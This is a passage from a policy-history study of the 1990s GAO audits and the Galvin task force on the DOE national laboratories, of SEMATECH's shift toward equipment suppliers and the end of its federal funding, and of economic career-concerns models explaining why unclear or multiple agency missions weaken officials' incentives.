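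GAO also thought DOE's daily supervision was hindering the laboratories. Some underwent as many as 400 reviews a year. After pipes froze at one site, DOE sent a directive to every laboratory, including those in warm climates. But the supervision had grown for good reasons. Rezendes had told Congress that Livermore could not account for property worth an estimated $45 million, and that Los Alamos had used discretionary research money to keep a canceled project going. DOE had responded with more rules because it had few financial ways to influence its nonprofit contractors.

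The audit is strong evidence of what managers believed, but weaker evidence that unclear missions made the research worse. The laboratories nominated the programs, and managers who complain about supervision have an interest in reducing it. GAO cited experts who said clearer missions lead to better performance, and economists later reached a similar conclusion in a model that predicts weak incentives for officials with many missions. But GAO did not compare results under clear and unclear missions. Still, DOE managers and the outside experts largely agreed with the laboratory managers that the missions needed clarifying.

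GAO recommended that Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary evaluate other ways of managing the laboratories and give the Office of Laboratory Management more resources and authority. If that failed, Congress could consider moving the laboratories to other agencies or creating a separate body to build agreement on their missions. GAO did not say what those missions should be.

### The case for broad missions

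DOE objected that the audit would force the laboratories into "tight mission-driven parameters" and leave them less freedom to do fundamental research. GAO answered that it wanted the missions to be clearer, not narrower.

DOE had a reasonable point, because expertise can remain useful long after its first purpose has faded. The laboratories had produced isotopes that doctors used in thousands of diagnostic procedures a day, and crash-simulation software from one laboratory had helped make cars and planes safer. Nuclear weapons designers could help detect secret weapons programs and trace smuggled material. The laboratories' supercomputers later helped bring them AI partnerships. A member of GAO's panel warned that if the government dispersed these assets, reassembling them could take many years and billions of dollars.

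This is a good argument for keeping skilled teams and expensive equipment in reserve. It does not show how large the reserve should be, or which projects should have lower priority when money is short. That uncertainty had hurt energy research. DOE had issued several national energy strategies with different priorities, and GAO's panelists found the laboratories' results disappointing for the money spent.

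Rezendes (1997), in *Clearer Missions and Better Management Are Needed at the National Laboratories*, reviewed 80 of DOE's largest projects from 1980 through 1996, many of which the laboratories managed directly. DOE had ended 31 before completion, after spending more than $10 billion on them. It had finished only 15, most of them late and over budget, and three of the 15 had never served their intended purpose. Rezendes named four causes: constantly changing missions, annual funding, poor incentives and a shortage of skilled staff. He did not estimate how much each had contributed.

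### The Galvin task force

O'Leary had already sought a second opinion in February 1994, when she commissioned a task force under Robert Galvin, a former chairman of Motorola. Most of its members were business executives or academics, and one was the chief executive of SEMATECH, a research consortium of American chipmakers. The task force reported a year later, within days of GAO's audit, in the Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Alternative Futures for the Department of Energy National Laboratories* (1995).

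The Galvin task force and GAO agreed that the laboratories lacked focus, that DOE supervised them too closely, and that they should work more as a single system. But the task force went further than GAO on the laboratories' size. It found it "ironic" that they were "searching so hard for 'new missions'" when important work remained in their traditional fields. It thought their budgets exceeded what that work required, and that they could not realistically keep their size by claiming new missions.

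The two also disagreed about what to fix first. The task force wanted to change who governed the laboratories, regardless of their missions. It proposed one or more nonprofit corporations, whose trustees the President would appoint mainly from science, engineering and industry. DOE would become a customer and stop telling the laboratories how to do their work. In *Alternatives for Clearer Missions and Better Management at the National Laboratories* (Rezendes 1995), GAO argued that the government should settle the missions before choosing a structure. It also asked how Congress would keep track of public money inside a private corporation, and how the government would keep its access to the facilities for national priorities.

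The former congressman Butler Derrick, a member of the board that received the report, said that anyone who expected Congress to hand over $6 billion without oversight was "living in a dream world". The American Institute of Physics' *Galvin Panel Suggests Rescuing Labs from DOE Mismanagement and Excesses* (1995) also reported a warning from Nicholas Samios, director of Brookhaven National Laboratory, that Britain's Harwell Laboratory had become little more than a job shop after its sale to private owners.

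The task force's own attempt at a mission was "Serving the Energy Opportunities". The task force defined energy as the capacity to do work and wrote that virtually everything the laboratories did was energy. A mission that covers virtually all existing work gives a director little reason to stop any of it.

The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's task force gave more precise advice on commercial work, and here it differed most from GAO's panel. The panel had listed commercial technology among the laboratories' four highest-priority missions, alongside defense, energy and the environment. Several panelists wanted to limit it to research that could help all industries and that formed part of the other missions. The task force did not consider it a mission and wrote that industrial competitiveness should be a by-product of work on security, energy and the environment.

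They gave two main reasons. Developing a product requires constant contact with customers, which a government laboratory rarely has. A program that exists mainly to meet an industry's needs also has to give companies a large say in spending, which is hard to reconcile with public control of public money. The laboratories were most likely to help with long-term research for industries already connected to DOE's work, and least likely to help with near-term development for other industries.

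The task force would have preserved some freedom by letting directors start unrelated projects with their small discretionary budgets. Once a project outgrew that money, the director would have had to find another sponsor or move it into the private sector. This was a usable rule for deciding when an experiment had become a new mission. O'Leary accepted most of the report but rejected its view of industrial partnerships, calling this "my only quarrel".

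### Cooperative research with companies

Those partnerships were mostly cooperative research and development agreements. Congress created these agreements in 1986 for government-operated laboratories and extended them to contractor-operated laboratories in 1989. DOE then had to change its contracts, so its contractor-operated laboratories did not start any until April 1991.

Under such an agreement, a laboratory and a company both contributed to a specific research project, which had to be consistent with the laboratory's mission. The government could contribute only staff, services, facilities and equipment, and DOE generally expected the company to match their value dollar for dollar, in cash or in kind.

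GAO (1994) compared DOE's program with those of the Army and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. The last three rows of the table come from samples of laboratories.

| | DOE | NIST | Army |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose most projects | Headquarters | Laboratories | Laboratories |
| Agreements begun, fiscal years 1991 and 1992 | 209 | 142 | 164 |
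| Share of research resources | Under 1% | Almost 4% | Almost 2% |
| Agreements per 100 scientists and engineers | 0.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Average time to start a simple agreement | 7.5 months | 1.5 months | 3 months |

DOE's agreements may have been larger than the others, but GAO calculated that DOE would still have devoted relatively less to them even if they were four or five times as large. By the end of 1992, DOE's two biggest program offices had provided $63.7 million for the agreements. This was 65% of DOE's spending on them, which implies a total of about $98 million. The weapons office could fund only about one in nine of the proposals it received. The program then grew quickly, and DOE began more than 300 agreements in 1993.

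Each agreement set its own terms for who would own, use and commercialize the technology, according to a summary of GAO's *Technology Transfer* (1993). *An Initial Look at Federal Offices of Research and Technology Applications* explains that the contractors' scientists were not federal employees, so technology transfer came under the Bayh-Dole Act, the law on inventions that outside organizations make with federal money. The Galvin task force worried that recent contract reforms had made contractors more eager to profit from these inventions, and that this would make it harder for companies to obtain them.

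Laboratories had to compete with one another for headquarters money, but companies usually did not have to compete to work with a laboratory. When a laboratory proposed an agreement with a particular company, DOE typically did not invite rival proposals or announce that public resources were available, nor did it routinely ask outside experts to assess the work. The task force thought this left the laboratories open to the charge of favoring their partners.

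### Capture or a search for funding

Companies benefited, since the task force found that the public subsidy was often very large compared with the new resources they committed. But it also found that much of the technology was of secondary importance to them or available elsewhere. That makes capture less likely, because an industry that controlled the program would probably have asked for technology it needed more.

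There is better evidence that DOE and the laboratories were looking for reasons to keep their funding. DOE officials told GAO that they had pursued large agreements partly because they hoped to show that the laboratories were still needed. They sometimes used an agreement to preserve expertise in a field where the budget had fallen. Competition for the money also led the laboratories' technology transfer officials to quietly advise researchers to share less with colleagues at other DOE laboratories.

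Elected leaders had encouraged the laboratories' new commercial purpose. Congress passed the laws, and the Clinton administration wanted the laboratories to form industrial partnerships to strengthen the economy. The change was therefore partly redirection by elected leaders. But the way DOE and the laboratories pursued it looks more like drift, because their own need for money and standing shaped which projects they wanted.

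Later cuts offer a rough test of whether industry controlled the program. *Senate Report 107-30* records that DOE's defense programs dramatically reduced funding for joint research agreements with companies, and that the number of new agreements halved between 1995 and 1998. GAO found that 12 DOE laboratories had substantially reduced these partnerships by 2002 and moved toward work funded by businesses and other outside organizations, with no joint research. Managers at most of the laboratories blamed the loss of dedicated federal money. Companies evidently valued some of the laboratories' work, but many of the joint projects had depended on the subsidy. An industry in control of the program would probably have defended that subsidy more successfully, although companies could also have lobbied for it and lost.

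Capture by the contractors is more plausible than capture by their industrial partners. DOE adopted open competition as its standard for management contracts, yet Rezendes found that it awarded 16 of 24 contracts without competition between July 1994 and August 1996. It conditionally decided to extend the University of California's three contracts, worth $2.3 billion, before negotiating the terms. These decisions favored the existing contractors, but Rezendes did not show that the contractors' influence had caused them. DOE may have feared disrupting the laboratories. By Carpenter and Moss's standard of proof, capture by the contractors is possible but unproven.

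### Reforms and the performance law

By 1998, GAO could list nearly 30 reports on how DOE ran its laboratories. *Fixing the National Laboratory System*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, described reviewers' advice as "a mountain of incompatible recommendations", some calling for new missions and others for new management.

For GAO's *Uncertain Progress in Implementing National Laboratory Reforms* (1998), auditors asked DOE what it had done about the recommendations since 1995, then discussed the answers with laboratory officials and 18 outside experts. Most of these officials and experts credited DOE with one real improvement, reducing its burdensome oversight.

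DOE had made less progress on clarifying the laboratories' missions. Its Strategic Laboratory Missions Plan of July 1996 described what each laboratory could do, but it set no priorities and was not tied to the annual budget. No official at the six laboratories GAO visited named the plan as essential to their own planning. One laboratory director pointed out that DOE had listed more than one laboratory as a primary performer for 12 of the plan's 15 programs. DOE was also drawing up "technology roadmaps", which linked research in a field to specific goals. Only a few fields had them, and officials expected to wait months or years before connecting them to the budget.

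DOE's main organizational change was to create the Laboratory Operations Board in 1995. The board had 13 DOE officials and nine outside members, met quarterly and could only give advice. The experts GAO consulted generally liked the board, but several of them sat on it. DOE never followed GAO's 1995 recommendation to strengthen the Office of Laboratory Management. One laboratory director wrote, "We have seen nothing yet," when asked about progress on focusing the missions.

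GAO blamed the lack of a senior official with authority over both the programs and the administration of all the laboratories. The program offices still controlled the money, so they could carry on as before regardless of any missions plan. GAO recommended a strategy with deadlines, named offices responsible for each action, and measures of success. DOE replied that it had made significant progress and would need at least two more years to finish. At a congressional hearing that AIP covered, Under Secretary Ernest Moniz accepted many of GAO's conclusions but defended the department's "steady progress".

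Rezendes had hoped that the Government Performance and Results Act of 1993 (GPRA) would help. It required federal agencies to prepare strategic plans and measure their results. In his 1997 testimony, he argued that Congress and DOE had lacked a framework for agreeing on the laboratories' missions, and that the law now gave them one. Each laboratory could have its own measures, suited to its work.

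The law required DOE to write down its goals but could not make Congress and the department agree on which mattered most. DOE's draft plan did not explain how its long-term goals related to its annual goals. In March 1997 the White House's *Status of Federal Laboratory Reforms* concluded that no agency's strategic plan described the future of its laboratories clearly enough to guide reform.

Measuring the research was difficult too. A policy analyst told Rezendes that the traditional approach was to "put a few bright people in a dark room, pour in money, and hope". DOE often measured its work with industry by counting the agreements the laboratories had signed, which showed how busy they were but not whether anyone had used the results. In 2009 GAO reported that DOE still could not tell how effective its laboratories' technology transfer was, because it had neither overarching goals nor reliable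 performance data.

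## SEMATECH and its change of purpose, 1987 to 1996

Unlike the national laboratories, the American chipmakers' consortium SEMATECH began in 1987 with a target and a deadline. Its members wanted to regain world leadership in chip manufacturing within about five years, and the federal government agreed to pay up to half the cost. By 1989 SEMATECH had shifted much of its effort to strengthening the companies that built the chipmakers' machines.

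### The founding bargain

Japan overtook the United States as the world's leading producer of semiconductors in 1985, and the Defense Department worried about depending on foreign chips for its weapons. GAO's *Federal Research* (1989) cites a Defense Science Board comparison of 25 semiconductor products and processes. Japanese companies led in 12, American companies in 5, and the two countries were roughly level in 8.

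The chipmakers formed SEMATECH in August 1987, and Congress authorized federal support that December. In the founding statute, now in Title 15 of the U.S. Code, Congress justified the money by citing the "national economic and security interests of the United States". It gave SEMATECH two purposes, to research advanced manufacturing techniques and to find ways of applying manufacturing expertise to a variety of chips. Neither purpose included a measure of success or a rule for choosing between economic and security interests.

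SEMATECH's own plans were more precise and defined progress by line width, the size of the finest features on a chip. The consortium planned to demonstrate production at 0.8 microns (millionths of a meter), then match Japan at 0.5 microns and overtake it at 0.35. It aimed to reach the last stage by the end of 1992, but soon moved the date to mid-1993.

SEMATECH's budget was about $200 million a year. The Defense Department was to contribute $100 million a year for five years through its research agency, DARPA, and the statute capped all government support at 50% of costs. The 14 member companies, including IBM, Intel, Motorola and Texas Instruments, accounted for about 80% of American chipmaking capacity, according to GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), a review of the lessons from the first five years.

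Each member paid 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, noted that this schedule was harder on small companies. A company with $50 million in sales would have paid 2%, while one with $3 billion would have paid 0.5%.

Only American-owned companies could join SEMATECH, which in 1988 turned away a Japanese-owned chipmaker with American operations. Irwin and Klenow identify the company as Hitachi's US subsidiary, while Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, name NEC.

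The government had little power over SEMATECH's research. The members agreed on the charter and only had to consult the Secretary of Defense and an advisory council about each year's plan. An independent auditor checked whether SEMATECH had spent federal money in line with the statute, the charter and the plan. The Defense Department could use the resulting technology and pass it to its contractors for defense work, but could not transfer it to anyone for commercial use.

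The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH was supposed to have seven business leaders and five senior officials, but in November 1989 it still could not meet because the Defense Department had not sent the President any names for the business seats. The council's eventual report on SEMATECH's work in 1989, *A Report to Congress*, described a partnership to promote "national commercial objectives". According to a note in the U.S. Code, Congress abolished the council in November 1993. A new Semiconductor Technology Council took over its advisory role.

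### Why the members would not share

SEMATECH first planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house, mostly on building and running a pilot plant in Austin, Texas, where members could improve their production processes together. Engineers on loan from the members would then take what they learned back to their own companies.

SEMATECH's members competed partly on their production processes, so each had a reason to hold back its best ones. Making a chip took more than 100 steps, and a manufacturer could not test the chips until the end. A company that had learned to run those steps well got a higher yield, meaning that more of the chips on each silicon wafer worked, which lowered its costs. Bringing its best process to Austin would help its rivals lower their costs too, and it could still learn from what the others brought if it kept that process at home.

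William Bandy, who worked on SEMATECH for DARPA, told Benzmiller that for some companies, sharing a process was "the last thing they wanted to do". He also recalled that members did not always send their best people (*Assessing the Success of Dual Use Programs*, a 2011 dissertation on DARPA's role). *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* (Ham, Linden and Appleyard, 1998) concluded that this reluctance was the main reason SEMATECH changed direction.

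Members did share some information. In November 1988, more than 200 member representatives attended a workshop on the design of SEMATECH's factory, and six companies planned to copy the technology. Several members later told GAO they had found that they were guarding similar trade secrets and struggling with similar problems. Members were evidently more willing to discuss factory design and shared problems than the processes that gave them a competitive advantage.

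Poor planning made matters worse. Bandy called SEMATECH's early strategic plan "junk" and recalled the consortium's staff arguing that such planning would make the industry less agile. Before providing money in May 1988, DARPA got SEMATECH to promise a detailed operating plan. It also required SEMATECH to spend at least 20% of its budget on research outside the consortium.

### The move to equipment suppliers

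Equipment was a much easier subject for cooperation because all the members bought production machines, and a more reliable machine would help each of them without revealing how any of them used it. The members also had reason to worry about their suppliers. In 1989 an internal study found that the members planned to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American companies. GAO thought purchases this low threatened the survival of the American equipment industry.

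SEMATECH responded by giving the suppliers higher priority. It reduced its work on manufacturing methods and dropped testing, assembly and packaging. Irwin and Klenow cite a trade magazine's figures showing that spending on projects with equipment makers rose from under $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, or 56% of that year's $233 million budget. GAO reported a lower figure, 48%, for all outside research that year. By 1992 SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

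The consortium also tried to change how chipmakers treated their suppliers. In 1990, members approved guidelines for sharing their plans with key suppliers and telling them how machines performed in use. GAO later interviewed executives at 26 suppliers, and 23 said relations with SEMATECH's members had improved.

Some of the equipment projects went badly. SEMATECH tried to revive GCA, an American maker of steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers. In 1989 it offered members GCA's improved stepper on cheap leases or for free, but Benzmiller reports that only four accepted. GAO's *Federal Research* (1991) found two projects with major American suppliers behind schedule.

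By mid-1992, SEMATECH appeared likely to meet its technical objective of showing that American equipment alone could produce state-of-the-art chips. This would bring the American industry level with Japan in equipment. Japanese manufacturers would still have lower costs per chip because of their higher yields, so the United States would not have regained the lead in manufacturing. GAO concluded that SEMATECH could not reasonably have achieved its original mission in five years on its budget.

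### Capture or a sound correction

The large members were well placed to capture SEMATECH. The members controlled the program. In its early years, SEMATECH asked each member to list its ten highest priorities and adopted the ones that appeared on most lists. Benzmiller argues that this favored big companies with similar operations. A small company with unusual needs might find that SEMATECH funded only the ninth and tenth items on its list.

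But the large chipmakers don't appear to have arranged the move to suppliers at the public's expense. DARPA had pushed for more outside research in 1988, before the internal study, and its officials supported the change. The equipment contracts went to suppliers, which together had one voting seat on SEMATECH's board. The large members benefited from better machines, but so did other companies that bought them.

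The members also gave up their exclusive access to new machines. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's money could sell it only to members for a year. After nonmembers and suppliers objected, SEMATECH reduced this in 1991 to a right to order and receive the machine first. Suppliers could then sell to anyone once a machine was ready, including the members' Japanese competitors. If the large members had been using the program mainly to shut out smaller rivals, they would probably have fought harder to keep the original rule.

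The evidence is therefore stronger that the change of purpose was a sound correction than that it was capture. The new plan let rivals work together without giving away their best processes, as the first plan would have had them do. The large members' influence over the choice of projects may still have amounted to weak capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, but nobody has shown which projects SEMATECH would have chosen under different voting rules.

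The broad statute made the correction easy, since developing better equipment could count as research on manufacturing techniques. If Congress had paid only for a pilot factory, SEMATECH would have needed new legislation to make the change. Its officials made a similar argument to GAO in defending their need for flexibility. GAO agreed that plans should change, but thought that a careful study of suppliers at the start would have led SEMATECH to fund them sooner. SEMATECH might also have built a cheaper factory for testing individual machines instead of a complete production line.

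### Companies that left or stayed out

LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that it had strayed from developing processes for more advanced chips and was giving cash to equipment companies.

All three companies that left were among the smaller members, which fits the theory that large companies controlled the program. But a company that had joined for help with its production process could reasonably leave when SEMATECH did less of that work, regardless of who made that decision. AT&T, one of the country's largest companies, also reserved the right to withdraw in 1994, according to press reports.

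William Spencer, who became SEMATECH's chief executive in 1990, tried to give members more reason to stay. Each had to disclose which projects it had voted for, what it expected from them and what resources it would contribute. SEMATECH also stopped counting a technology as transferred until it was working in a member's factory. (Staff had previously pointed to the number of reports they had published.)

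GAO interviewed executives at 10 chipmakers outside the consortium. Most said their companies were too small to afford the $1 million minimum dues, and the companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all. Five of the 10 still thought SEMATECH was at least moderately improving the American industry's competitive position. GAO suggested a cheaper associate membership. The president of VLSI Research, a firm that monitored the industry, warned that companies would have little reason to pay dues if outsiders received comparable benefits.

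Other critics objected to the subsidy itself. As supporters sought another five years of federal money, Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) argued that SEMATECH's record should be "a warning rather than a blueprint".

SEMATECH's members may also have paid less than their half of the costs. GAO's *Federal Research* (1992), an April review of SEMATECH's audited accounts, mentions an earlier finding that at least two members had included part of their contributions in claims for reimbursement. If taxpayers covered those claims, the public share was higher than the 50% limit suggested.

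### What the members gained

Intel believed that SEMATECH had saved it between $200 million and $300 million through better yields and more efficient production, in return for about $17 million a year. But this was Intel's own estimate, and it does not show how other members fared.

*Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996) used a survey of SEMATECH's members to calculate their private rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that the members had never consistently tracked the value of the projects' benefits, so their answers were partly guesses. Where a company would not guess, the study counted the benefit as zero, which probably understated the return. The study did not estimate the return to society, so it could not show whether taxpayers had made a good investment.

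Irwin and Klenow asked whether joining SEMATECH changed how much companies spent on research. They used financial data from 1970 to 1993 on 71 companies, including six of the original 14 members. They compared members with nonmembers, adjusting for each company's usual level of research, its age, its previous year's spending and conditions across the industry.

SEMATECH's members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research before 1988 and 11.4% afterward, while nonmembers' average rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. After adjustments, Irwin and Klenow estimated that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending by about 1.4% of sales. For the members in their sample, which had $20.7 billion in sales in 1991, that came to about $300 million a year. The reduction was relative to what Irwin and Klenow would have expected members to spend without SEMATECH, and members did not cut their research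 budgets in absolute terms.

Irwin and Klenow considered two explanations for what SEMATECH was doing. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that benefits the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to someone else. Their total spending should rise, and a subsidy may be justified because companies would do too little of this research on their own. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop repeating one another's work, so their total spending should fall, and they have a good reason to cooperate without public money. Irwin and Klenow thought the drop in spending supported the sharing hypothesis.

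A fall in spending could also mean that public money had replaced private money. Irwin and Klenow's model allows both to happen at once. It treats a company's effective research as its own spending plus a fraction of everything the consortium spends:

effective research = own research + θ × (1 + λ) × members' total contributions

Here θ is the value to the company of a dollar of SEMATECH research relative to a dollar of its own research, and λ is the government's matching rate, which equals 1 when the government matches every dollar.

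Suppose that 14 companies of equal size each contribute 1% of their sales. With the federal match, the shared budget equals 28% of one company's sales. If θ is 0.1, each company gets research worth 2.8% of its sales and can cut its own research by that amount, for a net saving of 1.8% of sales after dues. Without the federal match, the net saving would be only 0.4%. In this example, sharing would save money even without a subsidy, but most of the saving depends on the public contribution.

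In the model, SEMATECH's research replaces work the members would have done themselves. Flamm and Wang questioned this assumption. If two companies split the cost of preliminary research, each might start a later project of its own that had previously been too expensive to be worthwhile, so sharing could increase research spending. They also rejected the claim that sharing never justifies a subsidy, because an invention can be worth more to society than its inventor can earn from it, even when competitors cannot copy it.

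Flamm and Wang also found errors in the numbers. Irwin and Klenow had swapped their results for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. One estimate, reported as a drop of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about 0.01. Another, which gave more weight to larger companies, still showed a drop of about 1.5 points. Twelve of the 71 companies were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

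Flamm and Wang then added 46 companies and extended the data to 1998, but their estimates were still imprecise and varied with the method and the companies included. They concluded that SEMATECH had probably reduced its members' research spending somewhat. In their view, this reduction was not evidence of what kind of research SEMATECH was doing or whether it deserved a subsidy.

The evidence on other benefits is also limited. Irwin and Klenow found that members became more profitable relative to nonmembers but found no clear effect on investment or productivity. They warned against crediting SEMATECH with the American industry's recovery, because the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had limited Japanese competition, and the market had shifted from memory chips toward microprocessors.

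Flamm and Wang also describe a 1996 dissertation by John Horrigan, who studied how share prices reacted to SEMATECH's technical announcements. The announcements raised the share prices of members that both made chips and used them in their own products, such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, but had little effect on those of members that mainly made chips. Some signs suggested that nonmembers gained too, which supports the argument that the benefits spread beyond SEMATECH's members.

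### What the government gained

Benzmiller found that the government received no tangible return on its investment. Defense officials had wanted work on application-specific chips, which are designed for a particular use and made up most of the chips the military needed. They also wanted work on alternatives, such as X-rays, to the standard method of printing circuits with light. Government reports repeatedly called for this research, but SEMATECH gave it little attention.

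He blamed the terms of the funding. Congress provided the money as a grant rather than a contract, so SEMATECH did not have to deliver specific products. DARPA's representative attended board meetings but could not vote. Richard Van Atta, a defense analyst who had recommended work on both technologies in 1988, told Benzmiller that SEMATECH's managers could also ignore the recommendations of government reviews without losing money.

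Congress wanted the industry to lead and deliberately limited the Defense Department's ability to change the research program. GAO agreed with this choice because it thought companies understood their manufacturing weaknesses better than officials did and had a stake in the results.

Benzmiller relied on documents and five interviews conducted more than 20 years after SEMATECH's founding. Four of the five interviewees had worked on the government's side, and Van Atta had an interest in defending his own recommendations. But a 1989 comment from SEMATECH's chief administrative officer supports the main point. The officer praised DARPA for improving the consortium's planning without pressing it to do more defense-related research.

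Whether this was a failure depends on what the government wanted from its funding. DARPA told GAO that it supported SEMATECH because national security depended on a strong commercial chip industry. By that standard, a healthier industry was a benefit to the government even if SEMATECH never worked on a chip designed for a missile. Benzmiller's finding is more damaging if the government expected technology for its own use. The statute mentioned both economic and security interests, so either reading is possible. Benzmiller also credits DARPA with helping SEMATECH succeed commercially, mainly by demanding better plans and supporting the change in 1989.

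### The end of federal funding

The five-year commitment ran out in fiscal year 1992, but nobody had established how to decide when federal support should end. GAO said Congress could end funding once American chipmakers had caught up with Japan, reduce the federal share each year, or continue only if the money was likely to bring substantial benefits to the American economy, such as manufacturing jobs.

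The jobs test would have been hard to apply because a stronger American company did not necessarily mean more jobs in the United States. Several members were building factories in Europe and Asia, and some had formed alliances with the Japanese companies SEMATECH was meant to help them beat. Advanced Micro Devices, for example, was working with Fujitsu on memory chips.

DARPA proposed giving SEMATECH $80 million in 1993. In later years, DARPA would spend the same amount on whichever research projects best met the military's needs, including some at universities and individual companies. This would have given the agency much more control. SEMATECH objected that the money would move from technology its members could use in two or three years to research that might take a decade to apply.

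Congress instead kept funding the consortium. In 1994 SEMATECH announced that it would give up its DARPA subsidy, and the payments ended in fiscal year 1996. By then the American industry had recovered, and Congress had become more skeptical of aid to particular industries. Irwin and Klenow mention reports of an unwritten agreement in 1987 that the subsidy would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded, so SEMATECH may have given up little. The government and the members had each contributed about $850 million in total.

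The figures below are average annual budgets from Ham and colleagues, with the private contribution calculated from the public share.

| Period | Annual budget | Public share | Private contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988–1994 | $200 million | 50% | $100 million |
| 1995–1996 | $180 million | 50% | $90 million |
| 1997–1998 | $160 million | None | $160 million |

The members paid more after the subsidy ended, although the last figure includes dues from foreign companies in new international projects. For Flamm and Wang, the members' willingness to pay was the only certain evidence that many of them found SEMATECH valuable. The members might therefore have paid more from the beginning, but in 1987 they had little experience of working together and might not have started without federal money.

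The rule against foreign companies weakened as federal funding ended. In 1995 SEMATECH set up a project to prepare for larger, 300-millimeter silicon wafers, because the change was too expensive for any one company to lead. The project's 13 founding members included three European companies, three from South Korea and one from Taiwan. The project tested equipment from suppliers around the world and had no duty to favor American ones.

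Some former supporters in Washington worried that foreign companies would benefit from research American taxpayers had funded. SEMATECH therefore required foreign members of its new subsidiary, International SEMATECH, to get written permission before using unpublished data from the federally funded years. These members also had no guaranteed right to license its patents. No Japanese chipmaker joined the subsidiary when it opened in 1998. The original consortium reorganized itself as International SEMATECH in 1999, and by the time Flamm and Wang wrote, five of its 13 members were foreign.

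## Models and measurements of unclear missions, 1999 to 2023

After GAO's audits of the national laboratories, economists worked out why clearer missions might improve an agency's performance, and public-administration researchers looked for the effect in data on hundreds of federal programs.

### Reputation as a reason to work

Most officials earn a fixed salary, but they may still work hard because good results can lead to a promotion or a better job elsewhere. Economists call this motive "career concerns", and Bengt Holmström built the standard model of it in 1982. In his model, an official's results depend on talent, effort and luck. Nobody, including the official, knows how talented the official is. Outsiders see only the results and treat good ones partly as a sign of talent, so working harder today raises the official's future pay.

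Outsiders know roughly how hard an ambitious official will work and allow for it when they judge the results. The official has to work anyway, because someone who slacked off would look untalented.

Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this reasoning to government agencies with several missions. They found that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, and that total effort typically falls as an agency takes on more tasks.

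A simplified case shows why. Suppose an official has n tasks and outsiders see a separate result for each one:

result = talent + effort on that task + luck

The same talent affects every result, but luck varies from task to task. Let s be the variance of talent, a measure of how much officials differ in ability, and let e be the variance of luck, or noise. If both follow a normal distribution, one more unit of effort on any task raises outsiders' estimate of the official's talent by:

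s / (ns + e)

For a single task this is s / (s + e), which *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I* (Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole, 1999) derives for Holmström's model. The formula for n tasks follows from the usual statistical rule for combining several noisy measurements of the same quantity.

| Number of tasks | Reputational return when s = 1 and e = 1 | Reputational return when s = 1 and e = 4 |
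|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

With four tasks, outsiders have four readings of the same talent, so each counts for less. A unit of effort still produces one unit of results for the public, but the official's reward for it falls from 0.5 to 0.2. The table also shows that one badly measured task (with noise of 4) gives the official as little incentive as four well-measured ones. A mandate without a good measure of success can therefore weaken incentives as much as one with too many goals.

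These figures understate the loss on each task. Suppose the official values future pay and present comfort equally, and working reduces that comfort by half the square of total effort. The official then supplies 0.5 units of effort with one task. With four tasks the total is only 0.2 units, or 0.05 per task if the official divides it evenly.

This result depends on the assumption that all the tasks draw on one general talent. If each required a different skill, and employers paid for each skill separately, adding tasks would not reduce the return on any of them.

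### Fuzzy missions

In their 1999 paper, Dewatripont and colleagues call a mission "fuzzy" when outsiders are uncertain which missions the agency is actually pursuing. An agency can have four missions without any being fuzzy if everybody knows how it divides its time. They found that a lack of focus does even more harm when the mission is fuzzy.

Tirole's 1993 paper on the organization of government gives an early version of the argument, using the example of a student who can work on mathematics or Latin. Her talent shows only in a subject she has studied. Suppose she passes Latin and fails mathematics, and a university does not know which she worked on. It will guess Latin, but it cannot be sure. If it knew she had spent the year on Latin, it would give her full credit for a pass and count a failure fully against her. Its uncertainty weakens both the reward and the penalty, so she has less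 reason to study hard. In the examples Tirole and Dewatripont had worked out by then, uncertainty weakened an official's incentives in the same way, even though he put all of his effort into a single task.

A vague mission also gives managers an excuse for poor results. The director of a national laboratory that did poorly in energy research could say that it had focused on industrial partnerships instead. Tirole later argued that managers of an agency with a narrow mission are easier to hold to account because they cannot excuse poor results by pointing to another goal, whether they pursued it or made it up afterward.

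An agency's mission can become whatever outsiders pay attention to, regardless of what the law intended. If the Pentagon promotes weapons program managers for getting programs started and keeping them alive, the managers have little reason to control costs. Their superiors then learn little about a manager's ability from the cost figures, and so continue to ignore those figures. Tirole thought a clear law or a forceful leader could break this pattern by establishing what everyone should look at. Gifford Pinchot did this from 1898 at the US Forest Service, whose overall mission was vague. He made it an agency that managed forests rather than only studying them and teaching people about their uses.

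But a clear mission also has drawbacks. Tirole quotes the political scientist James Q. Wilson on agencies that neglect whatever lies outside their main task, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, whose power engineers gave less thought to conservation than to efficient generators. A balanced mission is hard to sustain in some versions of the model, because an official who is supposed to split his time between two tasks may abandon one if he has even a slight preference for the other.

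The 1999 paper also predicts that agencies with multiple missions will receive less autonomy. When reputation gives officials only a weak reason to work, politicians have to rely more on supervision. The heavily supervised national laboratories fit this prediction. So do managers of American weapons programs. Tirole cites an estimate that they had to spend 30% to 50% of their time defending their projects inside the Pentagon and Congress. Neither example tests the model, and the Energy Department had other reasons for watching its laboratories closely.

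### A model with lobbies in it

In the career-concerns model, employers judge the official's talent, but no company lobbies the agency for a subsidy or helps to write its eligibility rules. The model can therefore explain ordinary failure, when officials do too little, and drift, when they choose the task that is best for their careers, but it cannot explain capture. It also does not establish how many goals an agency should have, because four tasks done badly may still be worth more to the public than one done well and three ignored.

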